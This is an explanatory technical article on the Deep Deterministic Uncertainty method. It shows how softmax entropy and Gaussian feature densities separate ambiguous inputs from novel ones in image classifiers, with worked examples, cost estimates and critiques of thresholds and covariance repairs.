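# Separating ambiguity from novelty with softmax entropy and a Gaussian feature density

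## What are ambiguity and novelty, and why separate them?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks that give a probability for each class. Uncertainty quantification, a branch of machine learning, studies when those probabilities can be trusted. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU; Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) proposed one of its simpler methods, which computes two uncertainty scores from a single trained network. One score should rise when an input fits several classes, and the other when an input is unlike the training data.

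A network that sorts handwritten digits into the classes 0 to 9 has no good answer for a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9, or for a picture of a shoe. A million more labelled digits would not settle which number the writer of the scrawl had in mind. At most they would establish that people read such shapes as a 4 about half the time. More digits would not help with the shoe either, but labelled shoes would.

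The scrawl is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, or ambiguity. It fits several labels, so uncertainty about its label remains however much training data there is. The shoe is an example of epistemic uncertainty, or novelty, which comes from too little relevant training data and would shrink with more. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) list noisy sensors and disagreement between human labellers as other sources of aleatoric uncertainty. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is a network trained on a hundred dogs and a single cat, which does badly on cats until it is trained on more of them. Cats are a known class there, so epistemic uncertainty also covers sparsely sampled parts of known classes.

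An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one, as the shoe does. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that aleatoric uncertainty is only meaningful for in-distribution inputs. It measures the spread of labels that one would observe for an input, and if the source never produces that input, there are no labels to observe. The shoe therefore has no defined level of ambiguity between 4 and 9.

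The distinction matters because ambiguity and novelty call for different responses. In active learning, people label only the examples the network is uncertain about, and labeling the ambiguous ones wastes some of their effort. A filter for out-of-distribution inputs that mistakes ambiguity for novelty throws out digits that are merely hard to read.

### Softmax and entropy

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, $z_c$. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to one:

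$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k}}$$

Entropy condenses the probabilities into a single measure of how spread out they are:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

If a network assigns probability 0.99 to one digit and 0.01 to another, its output has an entropy of 0.06 (using natural logarithms). An even split between the digits 4 and 9 gives 0.69, and an even split over all ten digits gives 2.30, the maximum.

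This works well for the scrawl, since training on many such shapes pushes the probabilities towards an even split. The shoe is harder because softmax probabilities must sum to one across the ten digits, with no option for "none of these", and ordinary training does not determine how they are split for inputs far from the digits. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* that the confidence of a standard output layer depends on how far an input lies from the boundaries between classes, not on how far it lies from the training data. A shoe that lands far inside the region classified as 7 therefore gets a confident 7.

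### Disagreement between networks

One remedy is to train several networks and check whether they agree. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan et al., 2016) introduced this approach to uncertainty, called a deep ensemble. The networks share an architecture and a training set but start from different random weights, so each learns a somewhat different solution. The ensemble's prediction is the average of their softmax probabilities. Ensembles commonly use five networks.

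An identity from information theory then splits the entropy of that average in two. For $M$ networks with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$,

$$\underbrace{H\Big[\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Big]}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_m H[p_m]}_{\text{expected entropy}}$$

The expected entropy is how unsure the networks are individually, and researchers read it as aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information is what remains, the part that comes from disagreement between them, and it serves as epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble of two networks shows how the same average can arise in both ways:

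| Probabilities for (4, 9) | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both networks give (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| One gives (1, 0), the other (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The first row shows the scrawl. The second shows the hoped-for result for the shoe, where each network is confident but they disagree. Mukhoti and colleagues found this pattern in a toy problem with five networks. Mutual information was high only where there was no training data, while predictive entropy was high both there and in the ambiguous regions.

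One weakness of the method is the computation it requires. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Liu and colleagues measured 38.1 milliseconds per image for an ensemble of ten networks, against 3.9 for a single network. Another weakness is that the networks may agree even on inputs far from the training data. On a two-dimensional test problem, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, found that an ensemble was uncertain only along the boundary between the classes and certain everywhere else, however far from the data. Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, so it is also low wherever the ensemble is certain, even if the input is novel.

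Mutual information can be small even when networks disagree. If one network gives (0.6, 0.4) and the other (0.4, 0.6), they favour different digits, yet the mutual information is only 0.02. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) discuss this tendency to underestimate disagreement in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, but they still treat deep ensembles as the reference for judging methods that need less computation.

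### Density in feature space

The method that takes less computation uses the features of a single network. An input's features are the vector the network computes for it just before the final classification layer. If the features of the training digits form clusters, an input whose features fall in an empty region is probably something new. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that density in this space behaves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should, because it is low for an unseen kind of input and rises once examples of that kind are added to the training set.

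This only works if novel inputs actually get unusual features, which training a classifier does not guarantee. Van Amersfoort and colleagues named this failure feature collapse. The network maps novel inputs onto the same features as familiar ones, which hides their novelty. In their example, two input variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are both normally close to zero, and the label depends only on the sign of $x_1$. The best classifier ignores $x_2$. An input with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1000$ is highly abnormal, but a network that has learned to discard $x_2$ gives it the features of an ordinary input.

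Whether this is a fault depends on what $x_2$ represents. A value of 1000 should be flagged if $x_2$ is a medical measurement, but can safely be ignored if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The labels alone don't show which case applies, and making a network keep track of everything in its input can make classification harder.

Spectral normalization is the usual way to keep distant inputs from ending up with nearly identical features. It rescales a layer's weights during training so that their largest singular value (the most the layer can stretch any input) stays at or below a chosen limit. This should work in networks whose blocks add a correction to their input instead of replacing it.

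### How to score a detector

Studies of novelty detection mostly report AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other. Suppose a novelty score gives two shoes 0.9 and 0.4, and three digits 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first shoe outranks all three digits and the second outranks two, so the shoe ranks higher in five of the six possible pairs and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't be used to set the threshold above which a system should reject an input.

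### From the Mahalanobis score to DDU

DDU put together parts that already existed. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, took an ordinary trained classifier and computed the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class, along with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The covariance describes how features vary around their class mean. Their Mahalanobis score for an input with features $f(x)$ is

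$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

This score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, scaled to account for the natural spread of the features. The justification given is that if the features of each class followed a Gaussian with a shared covariance, the class probabilities would have exactly the softmax form, so a network with a softmax output might have features distributed roughly this way.

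For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the novel inputs, the plain score reached an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the largest softmax probability. Slightly changing each input to improve its score and taking a weighted combination of scores from several layers raised the AUROC to 0.991. Mukhoti and colleagues suspect that the score needed these additions because training had not constrained the feature space.

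Two methods from 2020 changed the training. Van Amersfoort and colleagues replaced the softmax layer with a learned centre for each class and used the distance to the nearest centre as the uncertainty. Their method, Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), counters feature collapse with a penalty that discourages the output from responding too weakly or too strongly to small changes in the input. But DUQ gives only one number, and a scrawl between the centres for 4 and 9 can be as far from both as a shoe is. The team acknowledged that they had no formal way to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart, and the software library described in *probly* (2026) still lists DUQ without a split.

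Liu and colleagues began from a decision problem. Suppose a model must give probabilities for every possible input, and nature may choose the worst possible truth wherever there was no training data. The best strategy is then a blend:

$$p(y \mid x) = p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)\, P(x \text{ familiar}) + p_{\text{uniform}}(y)\, P(x \text{ unfamiliar})$$

A classifier should rely on what it has learned near its training data and spread probability evenly across the classes elsewhere. To do this, it needs a measure of how far an input is from that data. The Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP) provides one by applying spectral normalization to the hidden layers and using a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows away from the data, as the output layer. Combining ambiguity and novelty in one predictive distribution is sensible for prediction but bad for diagnosis,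 because an illegible digit and a shoe can both produce a nearly even spread.

Liu and colleagues later wrote, in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), that practitioners should give equal weight to distance from the training data and distance from the decision boundary. DDU reports two similar quantities. It keeps SNGP's regularized features but replaces the special output layer with an ordinary softmax. After training, it fits one Gaussian per class to the features, each with its own covariance. Users check the density under these Gaussians first. If it is low, the input is novel and the softmax probabilities should not be trusted. If it is high, the softmax entropy shows whether the input is clear or ambiguous.

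SNGP's experiments found that its Gaussian process output layer improved detection of unfamiliar images, but they did not test DDU's alternative, which is to fit a density to the features of a spectrally normalized network. Liu and colleagues tested how well networks trained on CIFAR-10 detect images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is again perfect. A standard network scored 0.835, spectral normalization alone 0.859, the Gaussian process alone 0.887, and the two together 0.905. The network with spectral normalization alone took its uncertainty from a standard output layer.

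### A disputed division

Bickford Smith and colleagues question this division in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), arguing that researchers have given the two terms too many meanings. Some define epistemic uncertainty by density, as DDU does, and others by mutual information or variance, which are different quantities. They also criticize the entropy identity because, with limited data, the expected entropy only estimates the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data. That estimate can be poor even in simple models where exact calculation is possible.

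They would start instead from a decision and the loss from getting it wrong. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action, and its reducible part is how much further data should lower that loss. By this standard, DDU's density is an odd measure because it is not an expected loss, and adding it to the entropy does not give a total uncertainty.

Gillis and Trappenberg argue that the split is a modelling convention, and that the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the model and its inputs. For example, the scrawl is ambiguous when the network's input is a single digit, but it may clearly be a 9 when the input includes the rest of the postcode.

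These objections seem right, but the words can still be used in a narrower sense. If the kind of input and the list of classes are fixed, ambiguity is the uncertainty about the label that more examples would not remove, and novelty is the uncertainty due to a shortage of relevant examples. DDU uses its entropy score as a proxy for ambiguity and its density score as a proxy for novelty. Experiments are needed to determine how well each proxy works.

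## How are the two scores computed?

Once the classifier is trained, DDU fits its Gaussians in a single pass over the training set. One run of the network then gives both scores for any new input.

### Training the network

Training minimizes the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p_y$ over the training examples, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. This loss pushes the probabilities for an ambiguous scrawl towards an even split. If people label the scrawl a 4 half the time and a 9 the other half, a network that outputs (0.5, 0.5) has an average loss of 0.69 on it, compared with 1.20 for one that outputs (0.9, 0.1).

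The main addition to ordinary training is spectral normalization, which keeps the largest singular value $\sigma(W)$ of a layer's weight matrix $W$ within a limit $s$:

$$W \leftarrow \frac{s}{\sigma(W)}\,W \quad \text{if } \sigma(W) > s$$

Computing $\sigma(W)$ exactly after every update would be slow, so Mukhoti and colleagues mostly estimate it with one step of power iteration. Each step multiplies a stored vector by the matrix and its transpose, which gradually turns the vector towards the direction the layer stretches most. They chose a limit of 3 by cross-validation for Dirty-MNIST, a dataset that mixes ordinary handwritten digits with generated ambiguous ones. They also changed the architecture slightly so that it discards less of its input.

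### Fitting the Gaussians

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. From here on, $z = f(x)$ stands for an input's features, a vector of $D$ numbers, and $\ell_c$ stands for the logits, the numbers that enter the softmax. In Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments, $z$ is the output of the last convolutional layer. One pass over the $N$ training examples gives their features, and each class $c$ with $N_c$ examples then gets a mean, a covariance and a weight:

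$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i, \qquad \Sigma_c = \frac{1}{N_c-1}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad \pi_c = \frac{N_c}{N}$$

This is Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA). Fitting several Gaussians to unlabelled points normally takes an iterative algorithm, because it isn't known which point belongs to which Gaussian. Here each point's label identifies its Gaussian, so simple averages are enough. The fit needs no examples of novel inputs and does not change the classifier's predictions.

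### Scoring a new input

The density of a new input's features is the weighted sum of the class densities:

$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

The density score is $\log q(z)$. For each class, the Gaussian log-density is

$$\log \mathcal{N}(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c) + \log\det\Sigma_c + D\log 2\pi\Big]$$

The first term in the brackets is the squared distance used in the Mahalanobis score, except that each class now has its own covariance. The second term accounts for how widely the class spreads, because a Gaussian that covers a larger volume has a lower density at its centre. When all classes share a covariance, this term is the same for each of them and doesn't affect any comparison, but with separate covariances it must be included.

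With hundreds of features, the densities are often too small or too large for a computer to represent. Programs therefore compute log-densities and combine them with a numerically stable log-sum-exp function. One class usually dominates the sum, and the density score is then close to that class's weighted log-density.

The density score has no natural scale. In a network with 512 features, doubling every feature lowers every log-density by $512 \log 2 \approx 355$ without changing which inputs are unusual. A log-density of −500 may be ordinary for one network and extreme for another, so anyone who retrains a network has to refit the Gaussians and choose a new threshold.

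The entropy score comes from the softmax probabilities in the same run. Mukhoti and colleagues' published algorithm uses it only if the density is high. The recent implementation in *probly* returns the negative log-density and the entropy separately, with no combined total.

### Four points in two dimensions

A small example shows how the scores interact. Suppose a network has two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and two equally common classes, 4 and 9. The features of the 4s have mean (0, 0), those of the 9s have mean (4, 0), and both covariances are the identity matrix. The classifier gives class 9 a logit of $4z_1 - 8$ relative to class 4, so

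$$p_9 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(4z_1-8)}}$$

Bayes' rule gives exactly this classifier for these two Gaussians, so poor training cannot explain any of the results below.

The point (2, 0) is halfway between the means. Its squared distance from each is 4, so each Gaussian has density $e^{-2}/2\pi$ there. The weights are one half each, so $q(z) = e^{-2}/2\pi \approx 0.0215$ and the log-density is −3.8. The logit is 0, so both class probabilities are 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69. The table gives the same calculation for three more points. In it, "low" log-density means below −7 and "high" entropy means above 0.5. About 99% of points drawn from the two Gaussians have a log-density above −7.

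| Features | Log-density | Entropy | Verdict from entropy alone | Verdict from both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −2.5 | 0.003 | clear 4 | clear 4 |
| (2, 0) | −3.8 | 0.69 | uncertain | ambiguous |
| (2, 6) | −21.8 | 0.69 | uncertain | novel |
| (−6, 0) | −20.5 | about 0 | clear 4 | novel |

A test based on entropy alone accepts the last point, (−6, 0), even though it is six standard deviations from the nearest class mean. Its entropy is even lower than that of a typical 4, because it lies further from the boundary between the classes. The classifier gives class 4 a probability of 0.9997 at the centre of the class, but at (−6, 0) the probability differs from 1 only in the fourteenth decimal place.

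Entropy is also the same at (2, 0) and (2, 6), because the classifier does not use $z_2$. The density differs between them only because the features still contain $z_2$. Feature collapse could map both inputs to (2, 0), and then no density fitted afterwards could distinguish them.

Density alone has the opposite weakness. It rejects both distant points but accepts both (2, 0) and (0, 0), so a system that relied on it would treat a digit equally likely to be a 4 or a 9 as an ordinary one.

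### Temperature scaling

Networks often give probabilities that are too extreme, and an entropy computed from them is then too low. Temperature scaling corrects this after training by dividing all logits by one number $T$:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is the value that minimizes the cross-entropy on held-out examples. A value above 1 flattens the probabilities and a value below 1 sharpens them, but the most probable class stays the same.

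In the two-dimensional example, the point (1.5, 0) has a logit of −2 and an entropy of 0.37. With $T = 2$, the logit becomes −1 and the entropy rises to 0.58, above the cutoff of 0.5. The log-density stays at −3.5 because it depends only on the features and the fitted Gaussians, which temperature does not change. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore calibrate the softmax without affecting novelty detection. After this correction, the gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.85 percentage points for both their network and an ordinary one.

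With more than two classes, temperature can also change which of two inputs counts as more ambiguous. At $T = 1$, an input with logits (0, 0, −10) has an entropy of 0.69, slightly above the 0.67 of an input with logits (0, −2, −2). At $T = 2$, the entropies are 0.71 and 0.98, so the second input counts as more ambiguous. Anyone who ranks inputs by entropy should therefore fix the temperature first.

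### Choosing the thresholds

Whether an input is judged ambiguous or novel depends on the thresholds for entropy and density. Mukhoti and colleagues propose taking both thresholds from the training set, and they treat all points with "density lower than 99% quantile" as out-of-distribution. Taken literally, this rule would reject 99% of the training set. They presumably mean the 1st percentile, the density that 99% of the training examples exceed.

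Their printed pseudo-code has a related error. It flags an input when its log-density is above the threshold. Both the sentence and the code make sense if the score is the negative log-density, because high values then mean novelty and the 99% quantile is the right cutoff. *Source code for fortuna.ood_detection.ddu*, a module in Amazon's AWS Fortuna library that adapts the DDU team's own code, uses the negative log-density.

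The training set is a poor place to set the threshold, because a cutoff that flags 1% of training inputs will probably flag more than 1% of new inputs from the same distribution. Training pulls the features of these particular examples towards the right class, so they tend to cluster more tightly than those of new examples. The Gaussians' means and covariances are also computed from the training features, and a fitted covariance matches the points it was fitted to better than it matches new ones.

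The second effect alone can be large. Suppose that a class has 5,000 training images, as in CIFAR-10, and that its 512 features follow a Gaussian exactly. Standard results for sample covariances then give an average squared distance from the class mean of 512 for the training images and 571 for new images from the same source. The squared distances have a standard deviation of only 30 to 40, less than the gap of 59 between the averages, so a cutoff that flags 1% of the training images would flag roughly 35% of the new ones. Real features are not exactly Gaussian, so the true rate will differ, but the cutoff should still flag more than 1% of new images.

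The entropy threshold has a similar problem. A network that fits its training labels almost perfectly gives nearly all training examples an entropy close to zero. A threshold based on those entropies would be so low that many ordinary test images would count as ambiguous.

The remedy is to set both thresholds on familiar examples that were not used for training or fitting. With 1,000 such examples, a cutoff at the tenth-lowest log-density should flag about 1% of familiar inputs, as long as they come from the same source. The choice of thresholds affects a deployed system but not published AUROC results.

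### What the method costs

Each training example contributes $D^2$ products to its class's covariance, so computing all the covariances takes on the order of $ND^2$ operations. Inverting the $C$ covariance matrices and finding their determinants takes about $CD^3$ more. At test time, the program multiplies one $D \times D$ matrix by a vector for every class, which takes $CD^2$ operations per input.

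How much this matters depends on the dataset. The table compares CIFAR-10 with ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are common image networks with 18 and 50 layers.

| | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images, $N$ | 50,000 | 1,281,167 |
| Classes, $C$ | 10 | 1,000 |
| Features, $D$ | 512 | 2,048 |
| Covariances, $ND^2$ | 13 billion | 5.4 trillion |
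| Inverses and determinants, $CD^3$ | 1.3 billion | 8.6 trillion |
| Scoring one image, $CD^2$ | 2.6 million | 4.2 billion |

Fitting takes little compute in both cases. Even on ImageNet, it takes 14 trillion operations, well under 1% of what the network uses to process the training set once.

Scoring adds less than 1% to the network's own computation on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it roughly doubles the computation, because ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion multiplications per image and the density needs about as many again. The thousand covariance matrices, each 2,048 by 2,048, hold 4.2 billion numbers and take up about 17 gigabytes in single precision, while the network's weights fit in about a tenth of a gigabyte. DDU still needs less computation than an ensemble of three networks on ImageNet, but it can need far more memory.

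Mukhoti and colleagues measured running times on semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel of an image. They treated each pixel as a separate example and fitted one Gaussian per class, regardless of the pixel's position in the image. One of the alternatives they compared, MC dropout, runs the same network several times with random parts switched off.

| Method | Time per image (ms) |
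|---|---|
| Single softmax network | 275 |
| DDU | 264 |
| Deep ensemble of three networks | 876 |
| MC dropout with five runs | 1,577 |

DDU cannot be faster than the same network without a density, because it does everything that network does and also computes the density. The 11-millisecond difference must come from variation between measurements or from a timing that left out the density step. The comparison with the ensemble is more informative, because running three networks takes about three times as long as running one. Segmentation on Pascal VOC also suits DDU, because the dataset has only about twenty classes.

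### Classes with too few examples

The log-density formula uses the inverse and determinant of each class's covariance, so each class needs enough examples to make its covariance invertible. For example, two points in a plane always lie on a line, so a covariance computed from them has no variance across that line. Its determinant is zero and it has no inverse. In general, a covariance computed from $N_c$ examples has rank at most $N_c - 1$. If a class has no more examples than there are features, its covariance is singular and its log-density is undefined.

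ImageNet with ResNet-50 fails this condition by a wide margin. An average class has about 1,281 images, while the network has 2,048 features, so at least 768 directions in feature space have no measured variance. Several of Mukhoti and colleagues' other experiments fail it too:

- CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and the main network in those experiments, Wide-ResNet-28-10, has 640 features.
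- Their active-learning runs on digits began with 20 labelled images and stopped at 300, or about 30 per class, with the 512 features of a ResNet-18.

These experiments must therefore have used some repair to the covariances. AWS Fortuna repairs them by adding a small constant $\varepsilon$ to every diagonal entry, which gives each direction at least that much variance. The code first tries the covariances unchanged, then sets $\varepsilon$ to the smallest ordinary double-precision number, about $10^{-308}$, and then to $10^{-10}$, $10^{-9}$ and so on up to $0.1$. After each attempt, it evaluates every class's log-density at every class mean and stops once all the results are valid numbers.

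This procedure finds a constant that makes the calculation run, but that constant may not be good for detecting novelty. Along a direction with no measured variance, moving one unit away from the class mean lowers the log-density by $1/(2\varepsilon)$, which is 5 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and 5 billion if it is $10^{-10}$. With a small constant, the score therefore depends almost entirely on how far an input is from the class mean along directions in which the class's training examples don't vary. That distance may be a reasonable sign of novelty, but ordinary test images also differ from the mean in those directions. Rounding errors can also make a singular matrix look barely invertible, and the code then accepts it with little or no correction.

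One of DDU's checks probably shows this effect. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 1%, 2% and 10% of Dirty-MNIST and found that the density of test digits rose with more data while the entropy stayed about the same, as measures of novelty and ambiguity should. But the log-densities in their plot extend to around $-8 \times 10^{14}$. One percent of the dataset is 1,200 images, or about 120 per class, which is too few for the covariances of 512 features to have full rank. At 10% there are about 1,200 per class, and they can. Some of the rise is genuine, because additional examples cover more directions, but its enormous size most likely comes from dividing by variances close to zero.

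The constant also distorts comparisons between classes. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$, every direction without measured variance adds about 11.5 to the log-density at the centre of a class. A class with fewer examples has more such directions, so its centre can appear denser for that reason alone. The Mahalanobis score largely avoids the rank problem because it uses a single covariance for all classes, pooled from every training image.

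AWS Fortuna also departs from the formula by summing the class densities without the weights $\pi_c$. If all classes are equally common, this raises every score by the same amount, $\log C$, and changes no ranking. If one class is nine times as common as another, leaving out the weights shifts their relative log-densities by 2.2. That would matter in the two-dimensional example, but it is small in a real network, where log-densities differ by hundreds or thousands.

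## Why not take both scores from one model output?

In principle, high softmax entropy could flag both novel inputs, like the shoe, and ambiguous ones, like the scrawl. The fitted Gaussians could also provide both scores, because Bayes' rule turns their densities into class probabilities. Mukhoti and colleagues argue against relying on either output alone.

### Entropy rises for two reasons

An ensemble's predictive entropy is the sum of its mutual information and its expected entropy, so it rises for both novel and ambiguous inputs. *JUCAL* (2026) therefore introduced a method that calibrates the two parts separately.

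Predictive entropy is the sum of expected entropy and mutual information, so it still indicates one when the other is small. If no input in a test has an expected entropy above $\eta$ and two inputs differ in predictive entropy by more than $\eta$, the one with the higher predictive entropy must also have the higher mutual information. Mukhoti and colleagues use this to explain why earlier studies found that predictive entropy detects novel inputs better than mutual information does. Standard image datasets contain few ambiguous examples, so high entropy nearly always comes from novelty.

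This argument explains why predictive entropy does about as well as mutual information, but not why it would do better. The paper's results are mixed. With five networks trained on CIFAR-10, predictive entropy had the higher AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images (0.921 against 0.913), but mutual information did better on Tiny-ImageNet, another set of small photographs (0.909 against 0.901). If the argument is right, predictive entropy should fail on data with many ambiguous inputs, which is what Dirty-MNIST was built to test.

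SNGP has the same difficulty, since it also gives one predictive distribution. Drawing many sets of probabilities from its Gaussian process could in theory separate ambiguity from novelty, but that would require the covariance between classes, which SNGP does not model.

### Single networks rank novel inputs differently

A single network has no disagreement to measure, and Proposition 5.2 in the DDU paper gives a reason to doubt that its entropy is reliably higher for the shoe than for the scrawl. Suppose an ensemble's mutual information is higher for input $x_1$ than for input $x_2$ by more than $\delta$, while its predictive entropies for the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Then at least one network in the ensemble has lower softmax entropy for $x_1$ than for $x_2$, by more than $\delta - \varepsilon$.

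The proof only needs the entropy identity and an average. Write $H$ for predictive entropy, $I$ for mutual information and $\bar h$ for expected entropy. Then

$$\bar h(x_1) = H(x_1) - I(x_1) < \big(H(x_2) + \varepsilon\big) - \big(I(x_2) + \delta\big) = \bar h(x_2) - (\delta - \varepsilon)$$

On average, the networks' entropy is lower for $x_1$ than for $x_2$ by more than $\delta - \varepsilon$, so the same must be true of at least one network.

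Here is an example with five networks and the classes 4 and 9:

| | Scrawl: (4, 9) | Entropy | Shoe: (4, 9) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of networks 1 to 4 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.67 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 |
| Network 5 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.67 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Average probabilities | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.67 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.67 |

The predictive entropies are equal, so $\varepsilon = 0$. The expected entropy is 0.67 for the scrawl and 0.55 for the shoe, so the mutual information is 0 for the scrawl and 0.12 for the shoe. Some network must therefore give the shoe an entropy at least 0.12 below the scrawl's, and network 5 does.

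But the other four networks rank the shoe slightly above the scrawl. The proposition shows that a network with the wrong order exists, not how common such networks are. It also requires the two predictive entropies to be similar. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\delta$, every network may rank $x_1$ higher. This is usually the case for a shoe and a cleanly written 4, because the ensemble's entropy for the 4 is close to zero.

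The argument also assumes that the ensemble's mutual information is a good measure of novelty. The proposition is arithmetic and holds whether or not mutual information has anything to do with novelty. Mukhoti and colleagues reason that because mutual information works well in practice, the entropy of a single network may not. This reasoning doesn't apply where the ensemble fails, as it did in their own test on Two Moons, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. An ensemble of three networks missed novelty there, just as van Amersfoort and colleagues' ensemble had. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute this to all three networks generalizing in the same way on such simple data.

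Entropy can vary between networks trained on the same data. Mukhoti and colleagues trained five networks on one-dimensional data, where each input is a number $x$ with the label 0 or 1. Both labels occur for $x$ between −4.5 and −3.5 and between 3.5 and 4.5, and there are no training points between −2 and 2. All five networks had high entropy where the labels were mixed. In the gap, their predicted labels differed and their entropies ranged from low to high. Someone who trained only one of these networks could not have known whether its entropy would be high in the gap.

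Mukhoti and colleagues found the same variation in real networks. Thirty Wide-ResNet-28-10 networks trained on CIFAR-10 gave very different distributions of entropy for photographs of house numbers. They also estimated how much the entropy for an input should vary between networks, using only the ensemble's average probabilities and mutual information. The observed variance was larger than this estimate in over 98% of cases. These results are stronger evidence than the proposition for the claim that a single network's entropy is an unreliable sign of novelty, although a score can vary between networks and still rank most novel inputs correctly.

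### Good densities and good probabilities

The opposite shortcut is to drop the softmax and get class probabilities from the Gaussians:

$$q(c \mid z) = \frac{\pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c)}{q(z)}$$

The entropy of these probabilities could then serve as the ambiguity score. Proposition 5.3 warns that the Gaussians that give the best density may not give the best label probabilities. The reason is visible in the logarithm of the joint density:

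$$\log q(c, z) = \log q(c \mid z) + \log q(z)$$

The first term on the right measures how well the model predicts labels, and the second how well it describes the features. GDA maximizes the average of their sum over the training set. At the maximum, the gradients of the two terms cancel, but neither has to be zero. If they are not zero, a small change to the Gaussians could improve either the label probabilities or the density while worsening the other.

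Suppose there is a single feature, with the 4s clustered around 0 and the 9s around 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. In each cluster, 4% of the examples carry the other label, so the correct probability of the label 9 at the centre of the 4s is 0.04. GDA fits one Gaussian to each class, which contains 96% of one cluster and 4% of the other. The means therefore move to 0.4 and 9.6, and the standard deviations grow to 2.2. With these Gaussians, Bayes' rule gives the label 9 a probability of 0.00007 at the centre of the 4s. A softmax classifier with the logit $0.64z - 3.2$ gives the right probability at the centres of both clusters. GDA's density is also poor, because each Gaussian is more than twice as wide as the cluster it should describe.

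Mukhoti and colleagues ran a similar test with three clusters in two dimensions and 4% label noise. They measured each fit by its average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better:

| Gaussians fitted to | Loss on labels | Loss on features |
|---|---|---|
| Labels given features | 0.179 | 5.300 |
| Both together (GDA) | 0.217 | 4.758 |
| Features alone | not applicable | 4.707 |

GDA came close to the best density, but its loss on labels was 21% higher than necessary. It also gave very low entropy to a point whose label was ambiguous.

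Their proof adds an overly strict condition, that both objectives can be met if and only if the classes are perfectly separated. Both can still be met when classes overlap, if each class really is Gaussian. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the classes 4 and 9 overlapped, yet the same two Gaussians gave the correct density and probabilities. The objectives conflict when the features have some other shape, as they do here because of the wrong labels.

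To check this on CIFAR-10, Mukhoti and colleagues compared accuracy and calibration error. Calibration error measures how far a classifier's confidence, its highest class probability, is from its accuracy. The calculation sorts predictions into $B$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the $n$ predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

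If a classifier is 90% confident about each of 100 images and gets 85 right, the gap between its confidence and accuracy for that bin is 5 percentage points. Averaged over 25 runs of a Wide-ResNet-28-10 without spectral normalization, the softmax had an accuracy of 95.98% and a calibration error of 2.29 points. The Gaussians had almost the same accuracy, 95.86%, but a calibration error of 4.13 points. With spectral normalization, the errors were similar, at 2.23 points for the softmax and 4.12 for the Gaussians.

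The Gaussians' calibration error of 4.13 is almost the same as their error rate of 4.14%. A classifier that always gave its chosen class a probability of 1 would have a calibration error equal to its error rate. The Gaussians therefore seem to have assigned probabilities close to 1 for nearly every image, including those they misclassified, and the entropy of such probabilities is close to zero. This is probably partly because small errors in the assumed shape add up over 640 features, and a difference of only 20 between two classes' log-densities leaves the less likely class with a probability of two in a billion.

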